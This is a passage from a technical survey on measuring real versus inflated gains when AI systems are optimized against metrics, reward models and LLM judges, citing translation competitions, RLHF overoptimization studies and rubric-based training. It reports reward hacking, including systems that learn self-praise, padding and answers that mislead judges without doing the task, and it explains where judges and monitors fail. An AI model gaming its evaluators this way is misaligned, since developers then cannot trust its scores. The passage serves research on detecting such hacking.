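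The human ranking also has errors near the top. A researcher with translation experience re-annotated nine entries' translations of 40 of the Serbian documents. On those documents, GPT-4.1 led Shy-hunyuan-MT by 93.8 to 86.4 in the official scores, but Shy-hunyuan-MT led by 85.8 to 82.8 in the new ones. A difference of one or two places in a single translation direction therefore means little, though a shift the same way in ten or more translation directions is much harder to dismiss.

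### The 2026 competition

For 2026, the organizers stopped using metrics to decide which systems people rate. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that all systems except obviously broken ones would get a human evaluation, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". The organizers also planned not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. To keep costs down, they would show annotators weaker systems less often as results came in. These changes address the selection problem but don't make the metrics less biased.

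System-level results suggest that trained metrics were still poor guides. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces figures from the 2026 competition between evaluators, which used soft pairwise accuracy to compare their rankings with the human one:

| Evaluator | Accuracy on systems |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 |
| Best-placed ensemble | 0.918 |
| chrF | 0.890 |
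| COMET-22 | 0.862 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.724 |

All three COMET models did worse than chrF. Metric interference would produce this order, since teams optimize against COMET models far more often than against chrF. But the 2026 task also required systems to follow instructions about tone, terminology and file format, and these metrics were not designed to measure that. The ensemble again did not beat the best single evaluator.

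The effect of selection is easier to see in the work of Kanojia and colleagues. They needed substitute references for 16 translation directions, so they had seven models translate 3,277 documents with various prompts and used metrics to pick one translation of each. Their first selector pooled the ranks from MetricX and CometKiwi. A language detector flagged 154 of its choices as the wrong language, and all but nine were real errors, such as fluent Russian in place of Kazakh. MBR-style comparison among the top three candidates still left 87 flagged, because several candidates could be in the same wrong language and raise each other's scores. The final selector relied mainly on MetricX and subtracted a penalty for the wrong language, which left no documents flagged.

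They entered the result in the competition, where it placed 13th of 44 systems when they averaged the human scores over segments and 20th when they averaged over documents. The outcome depended on which model's translation the selector had kept. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also competed on its own, gives a fixed point of comparison:

| Source of the chosen translation | Segments | ESA of the choice | ESA of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
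|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini | 4,912 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| An open model | 2,541 | 65.2 | 82.5 |

Gemini's scores are almost the same in both rows, so the second group of texts was no harder. Over all these segments, the selected translations scored about 6.8 points below Gemini's own entry, even though the selector could choose Gemini's output for any document. The selected set did better on MetricX, with an average penalty of 4.01 against 4.49 for the best closed model alone. Annotators did not rate that closed model's translations under the same prompts, so the two differences aren't strictly comparable, but the prompts are unlikely to explain a loss this large.

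Kanojia and colleagues warn that some of the candidate models may have been tuned on the same kinds of metric that the selector used. If so, the metric had shaped those translations before the selector compared them. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' entry, which used pairwise judging to select translations, was among the six strongest systems. It scored 81.3 and 79.6 on the same two groups of segments, below Gemini 3.1 Pro on both, but it did not collapse on the second group. Both models that produced its candidates were strong, so the judge had fewer chances to make a serious mistake.

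## Held-out reward models and overoptimization curves

Researchers who study RLHF measure quality before, during and after optimization. As they optimize a language model against a reward model, they score its output at several stages with both that reward model and a held-out evaluator. They then plot both scores against the amount of optimization.

If both scores are on the same scale and the held-out evaluator is accurate, the gap between the curves at any point in training is the inflated gain. If the held-out curve rises more slowly than the target evaluator's curve, the gain is real but exaggerated, and if it turns down, the system is being overoptimized. Developers can also see from the plot where training should have stopped.

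### Summaries that people came to like less

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human judgments to plot the second curve. They trained a reward model on human choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then ran reinforcement learning (RL) several times with KL penalties of different strengths to produce models at different distances from the starting one. Labelers compared each model's summaries with the original posters' own summaries.

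Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimization increased, human preference fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N with up to 2,048 candidates, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE, a lexical metric, than under the reward models. ROUGE also became less useful for checking quality, as its agreement with labelers fell from about 57% on pairs of summaries from the supervised model to about 50%, which is chance, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback.

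They also tested their reward models on deliberately spoiled summaries. A larger model was not always the safer one:

| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B model prefers the better | 6.7B model prefers the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summary | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34% | 75% |
| Post's title | Title repeated twice | 85% | 58% |

A summarizer could learn to exploit each of these weaknesses. A developer can run such tests before any optimization starts, but they reveal only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test for.

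### Splitting the preference data

A detailed curve needs thousands of human judgments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a cheaper way to check a reward model's scores, which they used while training an early assistant at Anthropic. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward, and the other only scored the results.

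Bai and colleagues trained assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and scored them with a second, held-out one. In every case, the two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but the held-out model later gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive because both reward models might fail in the same way.

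The selection model S = Q + e shows how much this matters. Write the target's error as u + v, where u depends on which comparisons landed in its half of the data and v on everything the halves have in common, including the annotators, their instructions and the pretrained network. The held-out model has the same v but its own, independent u. If the two u's have equal variance, the correlation between the models' errors is

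r = var(v) / (var(u) + var(v))

As with two translation metrics, the gap between the models' gains then equals a share 1 − r of the inflated gain. Suppose that q² = 1, k = 2 and the error variance is 1, of which v makes up 0.8. The target model's score rises by 2.83, the held-out model's by 2.55 and quality by 1.41, so comparing the two models detects a fifth of the inflation.

Collecting more comparisons can make the check less sensitive. With enough data, u shrinks to almost nothing while v remains. In this example, the measured gain is then 2.68 under both models, although quality has risen by 1.49. The gap between the two models' gains has closed, but both gains are still inflated by 1.19.

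Both halves of Bai and colleagues' data had the same fault. To collect examples of harmful behaviour, they had crowdworkers pick the *more* harmful of two replies. The data therefore contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like, and splitting it differently could not add that information. Early versions of the assistant learned exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

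They found a sign of this problem without a second model, by comparing the assistant's reward scores with the range of scores in the preference data. Its harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were well within the range. This comparison takes almost no extra work, but a high score may also mean that the response is good.

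### When the prompts cause part of the gap

Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to chat with versions of the assistant saved at different points in training. They converted the workers' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The reward model predicted much higher ratings than the workers' choices produced.

Much of this gap came from differences in the conversations being scored, rather than from the assistant exploiting its reward model. During training, the assistant wrote a single reply to a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests, the models being compared had also written all the earlier replies. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. Comparing only the first two curves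 would have overestimated the inflation, because a fair comparison requires the evaluator and raters to judge the same texts.

They suggest another cause that affects any long curve. If version A beats B by 2 reward points and B beats C by 2, the Bradley–Terry model puts A 4 points above C and predicts that A will be preferred 98% of the time. Real preferences may not add up this way, so a reward model could be right about every small step and still exaggerate the total gain.

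### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each, by RL or best-of-N, and used the gold model to score the answers at every stage.

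They measured optimization pressure as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, it is possible to calculate the KL divergence without running anything. Rank all the answers that the model could give to a prompt by reward, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For a random answer, every u is equally likely. The best of N answers has density N·u^(N−1), and averaging the natural logarithm of that density over the winners gives

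KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Best-of-16 therefore has a KL divergence of 1.84, and best-of-1,000 has only 5.91.

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the gold model's scores, where R is the gain over the starting model:

- best-of-N: R = d · (a − b·d)
- RL: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-N formula has zero slope at d = a/(2b), where it peaks at a height of a²/(4b).

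For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.25, and suppose that the target's score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d:

| N | KL | d | Target's gain | Gold gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 2.03 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.65 | 0.95 | 2.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.74 | 0.66 | 4.08 |

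Quality peaks at 147 candidates per prompt, but anything between 16 and 1,000 gives nearly the same result. The whole gain would disappear only at about 24 million candidates. With b = 0.2 instead of 0.25, the peak would rise from 1.00 to 1.25 and occur at about 1,400 candidates.

The curves in this example part at the very first step. At N = 4, 0.40 of the gap comes from the difference between the initial slopes, 1.5 and 1, and 0.16 from the bend. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference in slopes as regressional Goodhart, the ordinary effect of selecting on a noisy score, and attribute the bend mostly to extremal Goodhart. So there may be no safe level of pressure below which inflation is absent. What a developer can look for is the point where the held-out curve begins to flatten. (In the real data the target's score was only roughly proportional to d, and they found no formula that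 fitted it well.)

The RL curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, at a height of b·d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is a gain of 1.8 at d = 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. The formula can't be right near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

RL increases KL divergence much more than best-of-N does for the same result, so a KL divergence that is dangerous for one may be harmless for the other. Stiennon and colleagues had already found with human labelers that, at equal reward, the two methods produced summaries of similar quality, but RL had the larger KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against the target's score instead of KL divergence, the methods looked more alike, though RL started with a wider gap between the two scores and then reached a higher peak.

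The best-of-N formula was chosen using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when tested with up to 60,000.

### Bigger reward models, more comparisons

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. For best-of-N, the constants *a* and *b* both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For RL, *a* stayed about the same and only *b* fell, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that larger models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

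A larger *language* model did not overoptimize faster. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started at a higher quality, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both, and the gap between target and gold scores was nearly the same.

The KL penalty, which developers add to RLHF to prevent overoptimization, raised the target's score at any given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so it increased inflation. Its effect on quality was the same as that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

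Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data beyond that. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

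Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they tried up to 8,192 candidates per prompt and recorded the highest gold score. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

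This growth is very slow. If the rule continued to hold, a developer who had gone from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would need about 1.2 billion to gain as much again. The exact form is uncertain for the smallest reward model, where log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every setting. The pattern also held when noisy labels, a third of which differed from the originals, replaced the consistent ones.

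The rule comes from a proof about an idealized case in which the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a KL divergence of K and M comparisons, no method can raise average quality by more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits how far a system can improve without moving, and the second how much the comparisons can reveal about which answers are good. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further can't raise this limit, and it risks overoptimization. The advice that follows is to let K grow with the logarithm of M. But p is hard to know in practice, so the formula doesn't give a developer a number to stop at.

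### What a gold model leaves out

A gold-model experiment measures how well one reward model imitates another. The gold model imitates annotators, whose choices are an imperfect record of what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. As an example of a gap between labels and intent, they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball.

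One of their published examples shows an error in the gold model itself. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, best-of-N chose "A sponge", and with 30,000 it chose an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored the sponge answer 0.48 and the pothole answer 0.55, so the experiment counts the change as an improvement, although almost anyone who knows the riddle would judge the sponge answer better.

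Mistakes of this kind make the gold curve look better than a curve based on human preferences would. The target learns from the gold model's labels, so it picks up some of the gold model's errors. When the language model exploits those shared errors, both scores rise and no gap appears. A human curve could therefore turn down sooner, at a lower peak. Aouad and colleagues' gold model is more than ten times as large and presumably makes fewer mistakes, but they too leave tests with human preferences to future work.

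The human curve that Stiennon and colleagues measured rises and then falls, as the gold curves do, which supports the general shape. But it gives no reason to expect the same values of a and b, and a developer who took a stopping point from a gold-model experiment would be relying on those values.

### DPO: overoptimization without a reward model

DPO uses no separate reward model, so there is no target score to plot. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) therefore looked only for the second curve. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven settings of the constant β, which controls how far the model moves from its starting point. For the second curve, they used GPT-4 to judge how often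 the models' summaries beat human-written ones.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, for all three methods. Models allowed a larger KL divergence often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, so these results don't support the logarithmic form over the quadratic.

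DPO's loss treats β·log(p/p₀) as the score of an answer, which makes it an implied reward. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often this reward was higher for the preferred answer in a pair. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO the relation was weak, and existed only because larger models did better on both. The training loss was no better as a guide. A developer who uses these methods therefore needs an outside evaluator to find the peak, and an evaluator such as GPT-4 also makes errors.

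A length penalty did not stop the overoptimization either, and may have made it worse. It changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the models were evidently exploiting more than length.

### Ensembles and pretraining seeds

Training against several reward models might cancel some of the exploitable errors in any one of them, as combining metrics did for the choice of translations. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using small reward models of 44 million parameters and adding wrong labels to their training data. With 25% of the labels wrong, performance stayed close to its best level even after 10,000 steps of RL. They concluded that ensembles removed the need to stop training early.

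Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about ensembles. They made the reward models in an ensemble differ by varying either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed (a seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices). Models that differ only in fine-tuning seed start from the same pretrained network, while models with different pretraining seeds start from separately pretrained networks. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, and the ones with different pretraining seeds generalized better.

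In terms of the split-data example, a new fine-tuning seed changes little besides u. If the pretrained network associates a confident tone with quality, every reward model built on it can inherit the association. A new pretraining seed removes some of the errors in v that come from the network, but leaves those that come from the annotators and the data. Eisenstein and colleagues still found several kinds of reward hacking that no ensemble prevented, because the members of each ensemble made similar mistakes.

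The two results may be compatible. Coste and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a gold model to produce their labels, so the labels were correct by definition apart from the added noise. Their experiment therefore could not include annotators' biases, which every member of an ensemble would learn.

A held-out reward model used to check for inflated gains should be built on a different pretrained network from the reward model being optimized, and ideally trained on labels from different annotators. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training toward one reward model may not improve scores on another trained on the same data, so even a closely related model can reveal some inflation.

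### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good reward model?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far that choice can be trusted. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most written by real users and not published before. In five of its six subject areas, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model averaged 84%, but scored only 66% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

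The sixth area, "Ties", bears directly on inflation. When the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, seven answers are equally correct, so any difference in their rewards is error, and selecting among them can raise the score without improving the answer. Malik and colleagues check whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The model with the best average scored 81 on Ties, lower than the 91 scored by a model with a lower average.

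Benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results and were a weaker but still useful signal for RL. A likely reason is that both the benchmark and best-of-N involve choosing among finished answers, whereas RL produces new kinds of answers that the benchmark doesn't contain.

RL results also depended on the match between the reward model and the language model. Quality could drop considerably when the two had different origins, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score was not necessarily the best one for training. This finding concerns the target evaluator, so a developer can still train with a reward model from the language model's family and check with one from another family, an approach the results on ensembles support. But the second reward model may be less accurate on the language model's answers, in which case its errors would account for some of the gap between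 the two reward models' scores.

### Reweighting old comparisons

When a system's answers no longer resemble those its reward model was trained on, the most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons. Bai and colleagues repeatedly retrained the reward model on comparisons of answers from the latest assistant. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained partly on these newer comparisons.

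Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get some of the benefit without new labels. They retrain the reward model during RL on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the system now writes. If p₀ is an answer's probability under the starting model and p its probability now, a comparison between y₊ and y₋ gets the weight

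w = [ p(y₊) · p(y₋) ] / [ p₀(y₊) · p₀(y₋) ]

When both answers in a pair become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. The method did better than standard RLHF and DPO on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

For long answers the weights can become extreme. If two answers have 200 tokens each and every token has become 5% more likely, their comparison gets a weight of about 300 million and outweighs all the others. Ackermann and colleagues can flatten the weights by raising them to a power below 1. A power of 0.1 reduces this weight to about 7.

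Reweighting can only emphasize existing comparisons, and there may be no relevant ones when training leads a system to write something no annotator ever saw, as when translation systems began answering in the wrong language. Reweighting also leaves the annotators' errors in the data. A retrained reward model is therefore a better training target than the old one, but a poor held-out check on the old one, because both were trained on comparisons from the same annotators.

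### Detectors inside the reward model

Another approach uses a reward model's internal representation of an answer instead of its score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a short vector z. The training objective favors vectors that predict human preference and penalizes any other information they carry about the text. The researchers noticed that answers which exploit the reward model have vectors far from those of the language model's answers before RL.

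To measure this, they take the average μ of the earlier answers' vectors and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the vectors spread in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new answer is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance D measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If the earlier vectors follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, which gives a p-value for each new answer. Answers with a p-value below, say, 0.01 count as outliers, and the share of outliers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). If the system had not changed, about 1% of answers would be outliers by chance. Miao and colleagues propose tracking MOP during training and stopping when it rises.

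Measuring how far answers have moved from the ones the model gave before RL needs no additional preference data, unlike a second reward model. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked answers stood out, and Miao and colleagues report that normal answers stayed close to the old ones. But RLHF is meant to change the answers, and a system that had learned to do something both new and good might also move far from its old ones.

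The detector could also miss errors that leave an answer looking ordinary. InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict the annotators' preferences. If the annotators seldom noticed false statements, the vector may not encode whether a statement is true, and a fluent falsehood, like the invented stock shortage in translation, would be grouped with the normal answers.

It is hard to tell from the published tests how often this happens, because they used GPT-4 to label which answers were hacked. A fault that both GPT-4 and the detector miss counts as a success, and a fault that only the detector catches counts as a false alarm.

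## LLM judges as held-out evaluators

A second reward model trained on the same comparisons as the first learns the same annotators' mistakes. An LLM judge seems to avoid this problem, because nobody fitted it to those comparisons, and a developer can change what it looks for by rewriting its prompt. But it is an independent check only if its errors don't rise along with the target evaluator's. As with a second metric, the correlation r between the two evaluators' errors determines how much of the inflated gain the judge repeats. Four kinds of connection can raise r:

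- Model family: the judge and the target evaluator may be versions of one model, or have the same developer.
- Training data: the optimized system may have learned from text that the judge or a related model wrote.
- Prompt or rubric: two unrelated models that follow the same checklist will both overlook whatever it leaves out.
- Surface features: both may give higher scores to long answers, headings or a confident tone.

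An LLM judge can be similar to the optimized evaluator in one respect and different in another. Liu and colleagues trained their WALAR translation system with MetricX as the reward and checked it with Gemini 3 Flash. Google developed both evaluators, but only the judge used a human reference translation.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so their raw agreement says little about shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

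CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 49% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 3%, which makes 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is 0.5. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.)

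Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 models to difficult questions, marking each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects ability, since better models are right more often. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

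Choosing a judge from another company offers only limited protection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This rate was about 2 percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, and more than 5 points higher for a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy. The most capable models, which make the most attractive judges, therefore tend to share the most errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

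Both studies measured inflated scores, which don't necessarily produce inflated gains. The judges in Kim and colleagues' study overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge that relies on its own answers marks a correct answer wrong when its own is different. Such a judge could understate a system's improvement as the system's accuracy approaches its own. Multiple-choice questions also can't reveal whether judges share a preference for a certain tone or layout, which a chatbot could learn to exploit.

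### Preference leakage

A judge may overrate a system trained on the judge's own outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the resulting students against each other. The test prompts came from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks on which an LLM judge compares pairs of answers.

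Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%. These are the scores for the GPT and Gemini students built on Mistral-7B:

| Judge's relation to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
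|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Distance may help less than the last row suggests, because that row's judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which may just have been worse at telling the students apart. Leakage also isn't universal, since the score was −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama as the two teachers.

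Leakage also depended on the training method. It fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO. This setup is closer to ordinary optimization against an evaluator, and the result suggests that a system copies a teacher's habits more from the teacher's writing than from its choices.

Li and colleagues traced part of the leakage to surface features by having another model rewrite the answers to remove one feature at a time. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, and to 9.8% without the original formatting. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of the three students had written an answer. So a developer can't rule out leakage by asking the judge whether a text looks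 familiar.

Correcting for leakage is difficult. On human-labelled pairs, GPT-4's rate of errors favouring its own students was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of errors against them. Neither a debiasing prompt nor paraphrasing helped, leaving gaps of 18.3 and 18.7 points, but a correction estimated on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3.

### Self-preference and length bias

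Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Benchmarks often leave the judge's model out of the ranking for this reason, but the results on similarity and leakage show that the bias extends to related models. AUTORANK's two LLM judges could therefore have favoured related systems as well as their own translations.

Length bias is a particular danger under optimization. If the target evaluator and the judge both overrate long answers, a system that learns to pad its answers will improve on both. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a length-controlled win rate to reduce this effect. In simplified form, it fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

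log-odds of a win = a + b · d

Here d is how much longer the system's answer is than its opponent's, in standard deviations, and b is how strongly length affects the judge. Setting d to 0 gives the win rate expected if the answers had equal length. Suppose a system wins 65% of comparisons, its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and b is 0.4. Setting d to 0 lowers the log-odds of winning from 0.62 to 0.22, which gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%.

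Using regression to adjust for answer length also removes real improvement when longer answers are better because they contain more useful information. The adjustment becomes unreliable if training has lengthened almost every answer, because few pairs of equal length are left to fit the regression. It also doesn't correct for headings, tone and other features that affect the judge.

### Training against a rubric

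In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as "mentions when to see a doctor". An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. The training judge was either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the results.

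Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the system had just begun to get credit and calculated what share of them all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress was eventually false by the panel's standard. A common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

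Mahmoud and colleagues found that the stronger training judge seemed to solve most of the problem only when the evaluation used the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained system's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained system's answers on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

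The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including things such as a fact, a warning or a format, and little penalized errors or padding. But the reversal doesn't prove that the untrained system was better, because the second prompt told the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to score conciseness. The verdict reversed when the instructions changed and the model families stayed the same, so a check that reuses the training rubric can miss a serious failure even with three strong judges.

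#### Curves from a training judge and a second judge

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) plotted for LLM judges the kind of curve that Gao and colleagues had plotted for reward models. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Scores from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, scores from Claude fell by more than 21 points from their peak.

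Yang and colleagues consider only whether the judges' curves diverge, not the size of the gap between them. If Claude gave every answer 10 points too few, its whole curve would be lower but still peak at the same step. A constant bias therefore can't produce the decline, but a bias that grows with training can, for example if Claude scores a style too low and the system uses that style more and more. A growing bias in the other direction could hide a real decline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that divergence alone can't rule out a changing bias in the second judge.

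One remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the system can't rely on satisfying the same few. With 50% ignored, Claude's average score late in training was 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science. Peak scores changed much less, so the method mainly helps developers who would otherwise train for too long.

#### When the second judge misses the harm

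In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge by giving a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The system learned to exploit the bias in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already common in good answers, because training on quality then made the feature more frequent too. By this reasoning, a bias toward length could be among the first a system exploits, since thorough answers are often long.

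One of these systems learned to praise its own answers. It scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, while a system trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a judge-based benchmark, it scored 10.5 and the other system 8.5. A developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have chosen the damaged system. When the training data was medical, Arena-Hard did reveal the harm from self-praise.

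*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B to label data for smaller judges, then trained systems against those judges. When the smaller judge gave a verdict without reasoning first, its scores rose while GPT-OSS-120B's eventually fell, so comparing the two exposed the problem. When the smaller judge had learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B, both judges' scores rose because the system had learned to write answers that mislead judges without doing what the user asked.

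GPT-4.1, which was not used in this training, also overrated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so a judge from another company might have done better. Still, a developer could not have detected the problem from the score alone.

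#### How much human raters have checked

Human evidence on these gains is scarce. Mahmoud and colleagues had medical and science experts check the panel's marking, but on answers from GPT-4 models, not the trained systems. Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes translation models trained on an LLM's rubric scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural fit and readability. Human experts gave the smaller model 2.74 out of 4, just above the best of five commercial translators at 2.69. This is evidence that the model translates well, but the experts didn't rate the version from before reinforcement learning, so their ratings don't show how much of the rubric gain was real. WALAR comes closer to a complete test because a separate judge and human raters both compared the system with its starting model, but its reward was a translation metric, not a rubric.

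### What a panel of judges adds

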